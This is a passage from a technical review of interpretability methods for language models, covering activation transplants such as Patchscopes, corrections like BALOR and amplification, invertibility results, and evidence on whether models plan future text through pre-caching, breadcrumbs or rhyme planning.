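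Differences in method matter mainly for the comparison with Claude. Among the largest open models, transplants and steering vectors identify the same ones as using the newline, so the choice between these two methods probably doesn't explain why some models use it and others don't. In Gemma 2 2B, the transplant confirmed the result from steering with features. But nobody has published a newline transplant for Claude, and its 70% can't be compared directly with the 63% for Gemma 3 27B, because Claude's figure counts lines that end on one particular word, while Gemma's counts lines that end on any word with the right rhyme.

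## How the receiving prompt and model shape the output

After a transplant, the receiving model usually writes fluent text whether or not the transplanted state gives it useful information. The model's defaults, such as Gemma's tendency to write about AI in healthcare, can hide information that the state carries. They can also make its text match the source model's, but such a match is weak evidence about the state because the two models often fill in missing information the same way.

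### Patchscopes as a general scheme

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe any transplant with two lists of choices. The list $(S, i, M, \ell)$ picks out the state to read: the source text $S$, the position $i$, the model $M$ and the layer $\ell$. The list $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$ sets out how to read it: the receiving prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ in that prompt, an optional function $f$ that transforms the state, the receiving model $M^*$ and the receiving layer $\ell^*$. The transplant itself is

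$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is a state of the receiving run. Several methods differ only in these choices.

| Method | Receiving prompt | Transformation $f$ | Receiving layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any, since it has no effect | None | Final layer |
| *Future Lens* | Hand-written or learned | None | Same as the source layer |
| Paragraph transplant | Start-of-text marker and double newline | None | Every layer, each from the same source layer |

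The scheme replaces a hidden state at one receiving layer, so the paragraph transplant in Gemma amounts to 42 such replacements in one run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest replacing several layers at once to keep later tokens from using information about the replaced word that remains in the lower layers, a problem they call placeholder contamination. This contamination may explain why their descriptions of famous people and places improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse.

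The receiving prompt determines which information from the state appears in the output. If the prompt is "The largest city in x" and the state of "States" replaces that of "x", the model may name New York City. If the prompt instead contains a few examples of names with descriptions, and the state comes from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model writes "Country in the United Kingdom" for the first two layers and describes Diana herself for layer 6. A neutral prompt doesn't specify what information to produce, so the output depends on whatever in the state most affects the next words.

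Transplanting clearly outperformed a trained probe on six of 12 tasks of this kind in GPT-J. It identified a company's CEO in 47.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the transplant was tried once at each receiving layer and counted as correct if any attempt worked, while the probe made a single prediction and often had fewer than 40 training examples.

### Matches that the receiving model supplies

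Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the receiving model needs the transplanted state at all. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B similar factual questions with either a transplanted state or the source text and no transplant. Llama answered 38% of the questions correctly with the transplant and 64% with the text, while Ministral answered 27% and 68%. The receiving model could therefore have supplied many of the answers from its own knowledge.

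To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and trained only the source model on them. No transplant recovered any of these facts. When they instead trained only the receiving model, transplants gave correct facts in 24 to 50% of cases, although the source model had never learned them. Guessing must explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers and each state got many attempts.

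In the experiments on future text, the source and receiving models are normally the same, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose that a state contains only a rough summary $\hat{x}$ of the source text $x$, and nothing about the continuation $y$. The receiving model can still write from

$$p(y \mid \hat{x}) \approx p(y \mid x)$$

and produce something close to the original. Li and colleagues showed that this is a realistic possibility. They trained a network to reconstruct the source text from a single state, then had a model answer the questions from the reconstruction. It did about as well as the transplant on half of the tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of shortcut severe and widespread in readers trained to describe hidden states.

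The same test would work for paragraphs. If a model continuing from the reconstructed text produces output as close to the original as a transplant does, the state need not carry any information beyond the preceding text.

### Purple broccoli

The opposite error occurs when the state carries something unusual but the receiving model gives the usual answer. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the states of "broccoli" from source texts such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and move them into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?" The model tends to answer "green".

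They chose pairs of colors by how often each color appears near the noun in a large collection of web text. For one group of nouns, the model clearly preferred one color without any context, and the source text always gave the other. For a second group, the model had no clear preference. The show rate is the share of answers that name the color in the source text. They asked each question with the colors in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option.

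Across two Llama 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, the show rate was on average 18.84% lower for nouns with a preferred color, with drops ranging from 11.84% to 28.47% by model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the preference tended to be stronger when the two colors differed more in frequency, though frequency alone predicted the preference only weakly.

The drop shows that the model's associations affect its answers, but it doesn't establish that they override information in the state, as Gong and colleagues conclude, because the same drop would appear if the states contained no color. A model that ignored the state would pick the source color about half the time when it had no preference, and rarely when it preferred the other color. Measuring how much the word "purple" contributed would require the show rate for the same nouns after moving a state from "Here is a broccoli", which names no color.

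The form of the question had an even larger effect. When the receiving prompt gave examples and left the answer open instead of offering two colors, Llama 2's show rate fell from 37% to 5%. Telling the model to rely on the evidence in the context raised Llama 2's score on a gender task from 35% to 82% but lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score on colors from 14% to 8%.

### Subtracting the model's expectations

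Gong and colleagues propose a correction called BALOR. It runs two prompts side by side. One is the receiving prompt $T$ with the moved state. The other, $T^*$, has the noun written out and no transplant, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", so it shows what the model would answer from general knowledge. At each step, the method combines their scores before the softmax:

$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\big]$$

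Here $l$ is the score (the logit) of token $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Some invented scores show how it works:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Written noun, no transplant ($T^*$) | 4 | 1 |
| Moved state ($T$) | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected with $\alpha = 1$ | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 |

The transplant narrows green's lead from three points to one, but green still wins with a probability of 73% if these are the only two options. After the correction, purple wins with 73%. Purple's lead in this example is $2\alpha - 1$, so any $\alpha$ above 0.5 changes the answer to purple.

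The version of the method that Gong and colleagues recommend raised the show rate for colors in all four models. This version adds each chosen token to both prompts so that they don't diverge.

| Model | Two options: plain (%) | Two options: corrected (%) | Open answer: plain (%) | Open answer: corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 49 | 5 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39 | 72 | 14 | 70 |
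| Llama 3 8B | 23 | 56 | 11 | 48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48 | 73 | 18 | 69 |

However, the correct answer in these tests is always the one that the model disfavors, and the correction pushes toward disfavored answers. If the moved state contained "broccoli" but no color, and suggested green a little less strongly than the written word does, the scores could be exactly those in the example, and the method would answer "purple" with no evidence for it. A test with "Here is a green broccoli" would reveal this, because the corrected answer should stay green. Using a colorless broccoli state as the contrast would be better still, since both prompts would then contain a moved state.

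For a paragraph transplant, the natural contrast is the neutral prompt without the transplanted state. Subtracting its scores should make default subjects like AI in healthcare less likely. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead separates proposing a description from judging it. Its method computes a vector from each candidate description and compares that vector with the source state, so a description doesn't score higher just because the model would have written it anyway.

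### Amplifying the state

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, suggest that some readings fail because the relevant information in the vector is too weak. Their remedy is to multiply the vector by a constant before the transplant:

$$f(h) = \alpha h$$

In one example, the hidden state of "Great" in "Alexander the Great" is moved into a prompt that asks for a description. Without amplification, the model describes Barack Obama at layers 4 and 5 and first gives the right answer at layer 6. With amplification ($\alpha = 3$), it gives "Ancient Greek king" at layer 4 and adds "of Macedon" at layer 5.

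Jacobi and Niv also amplify the output of a single feed-forward network, which is one part of the residual stream. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the reading changes from "Chemical Compound" at $\alpha = 3$ to "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12. They warn that setting $\alpha$ too high distorts the vector.

The amplification may work for a different reason. Models like Llama and Qwen normalize a state before each attention and feed-forward step, which removes the factor $\alpha$ from what those steps receive. The factor matters when the layer adds its outputs $a$ and $m$ to the state:

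$$\alpha h + a + m = \alpha\left(h + \frac{a + m}{\alpha}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 3$, what the remaining layers add to the moved vector has a third of its usual relative weight. Amplification therefore limits how much the receiving model can alter the vector. With a very large $\alpha$, the vector would pass through these layers almost unchanged, and the higher layers would receive a state without most of the usual processing.

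The comparison with ordinary transplants also favors amplification, because amplification gets more attempts. Jacobi and Niv tried at least six values of $\alpha$ and selected the best by embedding similarity, with 0.3 as the threshold for success, while an ordinary transplant uses only $\alpha = 1$. Choosing $\alpha$ on one set of texts and testing it on another would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra attempts. Jacobi and Niv's evidence for whole hidden states comes from a handful of short names.

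### States that fit no ordinary context

An amplified vector is three or more times longer than the states that the next layer normally receives. Even an unaltered state can end up in a situation that would never arise in ordinary text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, have a proof that seems to bear on this. They study steering, which adds a vector $v$ at every position:

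$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$$

The function $F$ computes the state at position $i$ from the earlier states and the current token $s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so prompts can produce only a finite number of states in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of a steered state matching any of these states is zero. This holds for random vectors and for the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two averages.

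The proof does not cover a transplanted state, because the source text is a prompt that produces it. The unusual part is its combination with the receiving prompt. According to an earlier result that Mishra and colleagues build on, two different prompts almost never lead to the same state, so the state of "in" after "Madison Square Garden is located" practically never occurs after "Tell me something".

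Their last theorem comes closest to a transplant. It assumes a vector chosen so that the steered state at one position exactly equals a state from another prompt, and shows that the states at the next position almost surely differ. But it assumes the vector is also added at that next position, whereas a transplant adds nothing there. The result also can't extend to every transplant, because if only the final layer's state changes, the next token has exactly the states it would have if someone had typed the receiving prompt and the new word.

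The theorems concern exact equality, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. Most new sentences also produce states that never occurred in training, and models handle them well. The mismatch matters only if it changes how the later layers behave.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless deviations from harmful ones. A deviation $v$ from a hidden state $h$ is harmless to a layer with weights $W$ if $W(h + v) = Wh$, because the layer's output stays the same. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on normal text. That pathway can still produce the expected output, which would seem to confirm a false explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because nobody knows which interventions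 on a real network succeed for the right reason.

Mixing parts of natural states can produce a state outside the natural range. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states form a disk of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives $(r, r)$, which is 41% farther from the center than either point. A transplant avoids this problem because it copies the whole vector, but it still combines positions from different texts. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined states from two versions of a model. On the paper's measure, the base version scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Putting some of the fine-tuned version's layer-12 states into the base version gave −0.48, well below both.

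Confusion in the receiving model is mainly a problem for negative results about future text. A confused model can easily write about the wrong subject, but it is unlikely to write about the right one by accident across many different texts.

### What a failed transplant shows

A failed transplant shows that the receiving model, with a particular prompt and choice of layers, did not turn the state into the expected text. Learned prompts recovered more information from GPT-J's states than hand-written prompts did, and in Llama a trained map recovered subjects that the transplant missed. The states therefore often contained the information even when the transplant failed.

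How much a failure counts against the presence of information depends on how often the reader succeeds when the information is present. Call this rate $s$. If we start out thinking that presence and absence are equally likely, and the reader never succeeds by luck, then after a failure

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1}{2 - s}$$

One failure raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 63% if $s = 0.4$, but to 91% if $s = 0.9$. Repeating the test on the same state adds less evidence than this formula implies, because a prompt that is unsuitable once will probably be unsuitable again.

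To estimate $s$, researchers can transplant a state that is known to carry the information, as Ma and Rui did with the rhyme word.

The information may also be spread over several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes transplants from the end of a record of 64 observations to the end of a record of 8. In Qwen3.8-27B, transplanting one position shifted the model by at most 2% of the difference between the records, while transplanting four shifted it by 10 to 14%. In Llama 3.1 8B, transplanting four positions caused no detectable shift toward the source and erased about half of the receiving record's own content. Without checking for that damage, one might assume the transplant had no effect.

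### Controls that separate the explanations

No single control covers all of these possibilities. The table lists the main controls and the results that would count against the usual interpretation of a successful transplant.

| Control | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No transplant | The text is just as close to the original | The receiving model's habits |
| State from another text | The text is just as close to the original | A general effect of such states |
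| Random vector of equal length | The result is just as good | Any disturbance would do |
| Several receiving prompts | Only one wording works | An effect of the prompt |

The right comparison text depends on the question. A state from an unrelated text shows whether content matters at all, while a state from a text on the same subject can show whether the transplant carried anything more specific. For paragraphs, the two originals should also begin with the same word, because the first word supplied to the model could otherwise account for the difference in output.

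A random vector is a weaker control because it lacks the source's content and also fits no natural context. It can still be revealing, since random directions produced some correct answers in the maths experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses a gentler version that randomizes only the change from the receiving state to the source state. Applied to a whole hidden state, this would be

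$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{receiving}} + \lVert h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{receiving}} \rVert\, \hat{u}$$

with $\hat{u}$ a random direction of length one. The disturbance is then as large as in the real transplant, but the receiving state remains part of the vector. The paper also includes a transplant of a state into its own place, which should change nothing, and a transplant at a position that no later step reads.

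Trying several receiving prompts helps only if the researchers report all of them or choose the best one using separate texts. Picking the best prompt after seeing the scores creates the same problem as picking the best of 64 continuations. When the same state produces different subjects under different prompts, the next step is to run each prompt without a transplant. A subject that still appears probably comes from the prompt.

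## Whether the carried information amounts to a plan

Even a transplant that passes all of these controls shows only that a state carries information about later text, not that the model planned that text. A model about to write about monster trucks needs information about the topic to choose its next word, and the same information helps predict the rest of the paragraph. A probe or transplant could therefore recover a good deal of later text from a state built only to predict the next token.

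### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named two ways information about later text can get into a state. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help the present prediction or makes it worse. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

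Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. The loss at each position depends only on the next token, but attention lets later positions read earlier states, so training also adjusts the computation at one position to reduce the loss at later ones. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the full training signal is

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

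The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ that helps at position $j$. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but it isn't trained to make those states useful at later positions. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, measures how much the model's performance depends on pre-caching.

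They began with an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each step a two-layer transformer reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

With the switch off, the answer is just the current number. With the switch on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous numbers, and the task is far easier if it computed each sine when it read the number. At $p = 0.3$, the loss (scaled by $p$) was 0.003 with ordinary training. With myopic training it was 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. At $p = 0.01$, each sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the loss was still far lower with ordinary training (0.096) than with myopic training (1.10), and probes found the sines in the model's states.

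Natural language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets about 94% of that reduction, all but 0.12, from states that were not trained for later use. The third row shows that the ordinary model gives up only 0.02 at the present token to help later ones. So breadcrumbs explain most of what this model gains from earlier text.

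When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. However, the models had already gone through ordinary training, and the myopic versions then had only ten million short texts to adapt, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished adaptation. The texts were also too short to show pre-caching across a long paragraph, and the models are all small by current standards.

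A transplant can't distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching, because it tests what a state carries and not why training put it there. In Llama 3.2 3B, which is about the size of the largest Pythia model, information about the subject of a coming paragraph could come from breadcrumbs, pre-caching, or both.

### A single state determines the whole prompt

There is a more general reason why finding future text in a state proves little. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token state. The argument runs roughly as follows:

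1. Take two different prompts $x$ and $x'$, and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights, $f(\theta) = \lVert h(x; \theta) - h(x'; \theta) \rVert^2$.
2. A transformer with smooth activation functions is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random choice hits it with probability zero.
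3. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head look at the first token where they differ.
4. Randomly initialized weights therefore separate the prompts, and gradient descent almost surely never moves them into the exceptional set.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

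If a state $h$ determines the prompt $x$, it also determines the probability of every continuation $y$, however long:

$$p(y \mid h) = p(y \mid x)$$

In this sense, the last state before a text contains everything that the model might write next. A state from the middle of the blockchain paragraph in the Gemma experiment does too, since the request had already named Mayan architecture. Yet transplants from such tokens recovered almost nothing about architecture, because the model couldn't use the information in an empty prompt. The theorem even covers networks with random weights, which surely don't plan.

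The theorem treats states as exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding among the ways to break it. A GPT-J state has 4,096 numbers stored with 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 50,400, that is enough to tell apart all prompts of up to about 4,200 tokens, so some longer prompts would have to share a state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only for real inputs, not arbitrary ones. For practical purposes, it counts a model as invertible if someone can find the inverse function.

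By that standard, a single state is hard to invert. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position. It recovers one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. Recovering a ten-token GPT-2 prompt this way takes at most about 500,000 checks. With only the last state, trying every ten-token prompt would take about $10^{47}$ checks, and they leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

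*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how much recovery depends on the method, even when GPT-2's states at every position are available and equally informative. On ten-token prompts from web text, the paper's search recovered 35% of prompts exactly with a small search budget, 66.9% with a medium one and 97.5% with a large one. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100%.

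A claim that a state contains future text is therefore informative only if it names a reader, such as a linear probe or the same model with a neutral prompt. One way to make this precise is a measure that Wu and colleagues mention, predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of readers, such as all linear maps. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average surprisal that any of them can reach for the future text $Y$ without the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest they can reach with it. For an unlimited reader that knows the model's weights, the state adds nothing to the preceding text, because that text determines the state. The state can help a limited reader, because the model has already done some of the computation. Comparing a state with the text before it therefore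 measures what information the model's computation has made easy to extract.

### Stories, and what the text already gives away

Jung and colleagues made this comparison on 2,000 stories written by four models. Another language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories and accepted 91.9% of them by majority.

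Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. The text-only predictors were also linear probes, but were given embeddings of the story so far. One embedding covered the whole text, and the other was an average of the embeddings of its parts.

The scores are average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A predictor that uses only a label's frequency gets a score equal to that frequency. The second column below lists the distances at which the states score significantly above this base rate, and the last two columns give gains for the next event.

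| Model | Events ahead | Gain over base rate | Gain over better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1–5 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1–7 and 9 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1–9 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 1–4 and 6 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Even for the next event, the better text predictor achieves 57 to 81% of the gain over the base rate. From the second event on, no model's states significantly beat both text predictors. This makes sense if the long horizon comes mainly from what the story has already established. For example, a quarrel between two sisters makes a later change in their relationship likely, and a reader can predict that from the text alone.

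The result doesn't show that the advantage ends after one event, because the tests could have missed a later advantage. A gain counted only if it was significant against both text predictors after a correction for 120 tests, and at the longest distances only 5 to 12 stories per model had enough events left. The advantage at the next event is also uncertain evidence of planning, because a model's own states may summarize its story better than another model's embedding does. A fairer comparison would use a language model that reads the story and predicts what happens next. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that stronger text-based predictors remain to be tested.

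They also tried to steer the story with a probe's direction. Adding it to OLMo's states at every generated token raised the average share of relationship changes by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, whose states predicted events best, adding and subtracting it both lowered the share at high strengths, and many of the texts degenerated. Even when states predict events well, steering with a probe's direction can therefore give little control over the story. Because the intervention continued throughout the story, OLMo's response doesn't show that any single state held a plan for the next event.

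### Ordinary text, eight tokens ahead

Exact words can be predicted only over a much shorter distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes on ordinary text lost accuracy steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies at any layer of the three models. Any effect missed because of sampling error would be small, since each accuracy was measured on about 21,000 tokens and is uncertain by only about half a percentage point.

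But the exact word eight places ahead is hard to predict. Many tokens are words like "of" and "the", and even a probe with perfect information about the passage's subject would rarely predict those much better than word frequencies do. The result is therefore compatible with transplants that recover a paragraph's subject, but it rules out the idea that states routinely encode the next eight words in a form that a linear map can read.

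Rhymes about as far ahead were much easier to predict, probably because a couplet fixes the sound of the rhyming word in advance, whereas ordinary prose rarely fixes any word so early.

### Horizons in grammar, mazes and written reasoning

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured this dependence on the task in small transformers they had trained. On text from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the computation before the output and the final state at a later token fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens.

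It stayed high on path-finding problems. In these, the model reads the connections of a small graph in random order and must write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the computation before the output was more informative about the second than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backward from the goal. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that the listed connections leave less uncertainty about the node next to the goal.

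Every problem had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier computation was also 7.60 times as informative about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as informative on long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think a good planner keeps several possible futures open in this way before it commits to one. But a model that worked out which nodes connect to the goal would produce the same ratios without comparing the two routes. Their measure can't distinguish between these two explanations, and they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

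Xu and colleagues studied written reasoning on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks. They describe both models as having a "myopic horizon", on the basis of three measurements:

- **The next words.** In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Longer forecasts worked only where the reasoning followed a fixed pattern.
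- **The final answer.** On almost all tasks, a probe on the first few states of the reasoning got the answer right less often than the model did when it answered without reasoning.
- **The length of the reasoning.** Early states predicted it well on two tasks, but there the length simply grows with the length of the input. Where it depended on the solution, as in a task about paths around a cycle, the prediction was poor.

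These are good reasons to doubt that the early states already contain the solution and the model merely writes it down. They are weaker evidence against planning in general, because a plan need not include its result. Someone can plan to count how often a digit appears in a list without knowing whether the total will be even or odd. The longer forecasts on tasks with a fixed pattern would fit such a plan, but they would also fit a model that just follows the pattern one step at a time.

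### What counts as a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues chose the most permissive definition, decodability, because it can be tested and requires no view on how the model works internally. They argue that a model needs some representation of upcoming content to keep a text on topic, and that agreement between two different readers makes it less likely that their results are completely spurious. They leave open how far the decoded information causes the later text.

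This definition suits monitoring, where it doesn't matter whether the information is a plan or a breadcrumb. But a monitor can usually read the prompt as well, so decoding the state is useful only if it improves on a prediction from the text.

Hanna and Ameisen object that decodability is too broad a criterion for planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the task requires no planning. They instead require that an internal representation of a later word or concept cause the model both to produce it (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the "is" in between, which is unlikely,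 since "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar test for individual components of a state. To pass, a component must promote a future word, and suppressing the component must both remove that word from the output and change words written before it.

These definitions don't match the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. The noun "accountant" helps a model choose "an" as its next word, so it is a breadcrumb by the definition of Wu and colleagues but a plan by that of Hanna and Ameisen. The stored sines are the clearest case of pre-caching, but they don't shape any output on the way to a goal. The table applies the criteria to cases from the experiments.

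| Case | Readable early | Causes the later output | Shapes the words in between | Useless for the present token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in twos | Yes | Not required | No | No |
| Stored sines | Yes | Very probably | No | Yes |
| "Accountant" before "an", Qwen3 14B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rhyme at the newline, Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes | Not tested by the transplant | Unknown |
| Rhyme at the newline, Llama 3 70B | Yes | Hardly | No sign of it | Unknown |

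The breadcrumbs argument therefore weakens the case for planning less than it first appears to. The paragraph's subject and the noun after an article are both useful right away, but for different reasons. The subject bears on each word of the paragraph separately, while the model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. Anticipating the noun is close to what people ordinarily mean by planning, though only over two words.

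A second task in the same paper uses the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Qwen3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got such verbs right. Hanna and Ameisen use this example to argue against the suggestion that "an accountant" is just a single unit to the model, since "is 1 dog" is hardly a single unit.

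The researchers who ran the paragraph experiments on Llama also distinguish explicit from implicit steering. In explicit steering, the model represents what the later text should look like and keeps generating toward it even if something disturbs the process. In implicit steering, the model follows well-learned patterns from one step to the next, and a disturbance can lead to different text. They consider the evidence for explicit steering in Llama 3.2 3B weak and the evidence for implicit steering relatively strong.

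Implicit steering is a fair reading of the paragraph results. In the Gemma transplants, a generic opening was enough to change the topic from astrophysics to artificial intelligence, which is consistent with that reading. Two texts returned to renewable energy after a long disclaimer, but keeping to a subject the user requested requires only memory.

### Evidence for a plan in the stronger sense

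A convincing case would involve something the request leaves open. Suppose two similar requests ask for a paragraph that ends with an animal of the model's choice, and one reliably leads to an otter and the other to an owl. An experimenter could move the double newline's state from the owl request to the otter request without changing any words. If the state contained only the general subject, the paragraph would still end with an otter. If it contained a plan that the model uses, the paragraph should end with an owl, and the setting in the earlier sentences should change from a riverbank to a wood at night.

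The result would be weak evidence of a plan if a good reader could guess the animal from the request, so a text-only predictor would first have to fail to guess it. One could also insert an unrelated sentence halfway through the paragraph and check whether the model still ends with the owl. A model that explicitly steers toward the owl should still do so, while one that only follows the last few sentences might end with any animal.

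Hanna and Ameisen's transplants between requests for animal stories were a short version of this test, and the animal rarely changed. Their steering experiments in prose were more successful. When they pushed models toward a chosen word, the models produced it and adapted the text before it. Both effects grew with model size, though the adaptation grew more slowly. This shows that larger models can prepare for a word once they represent it strongly enough, but because the experimenters supplied the goal, it doesn't show how often models form such a representation on their own.
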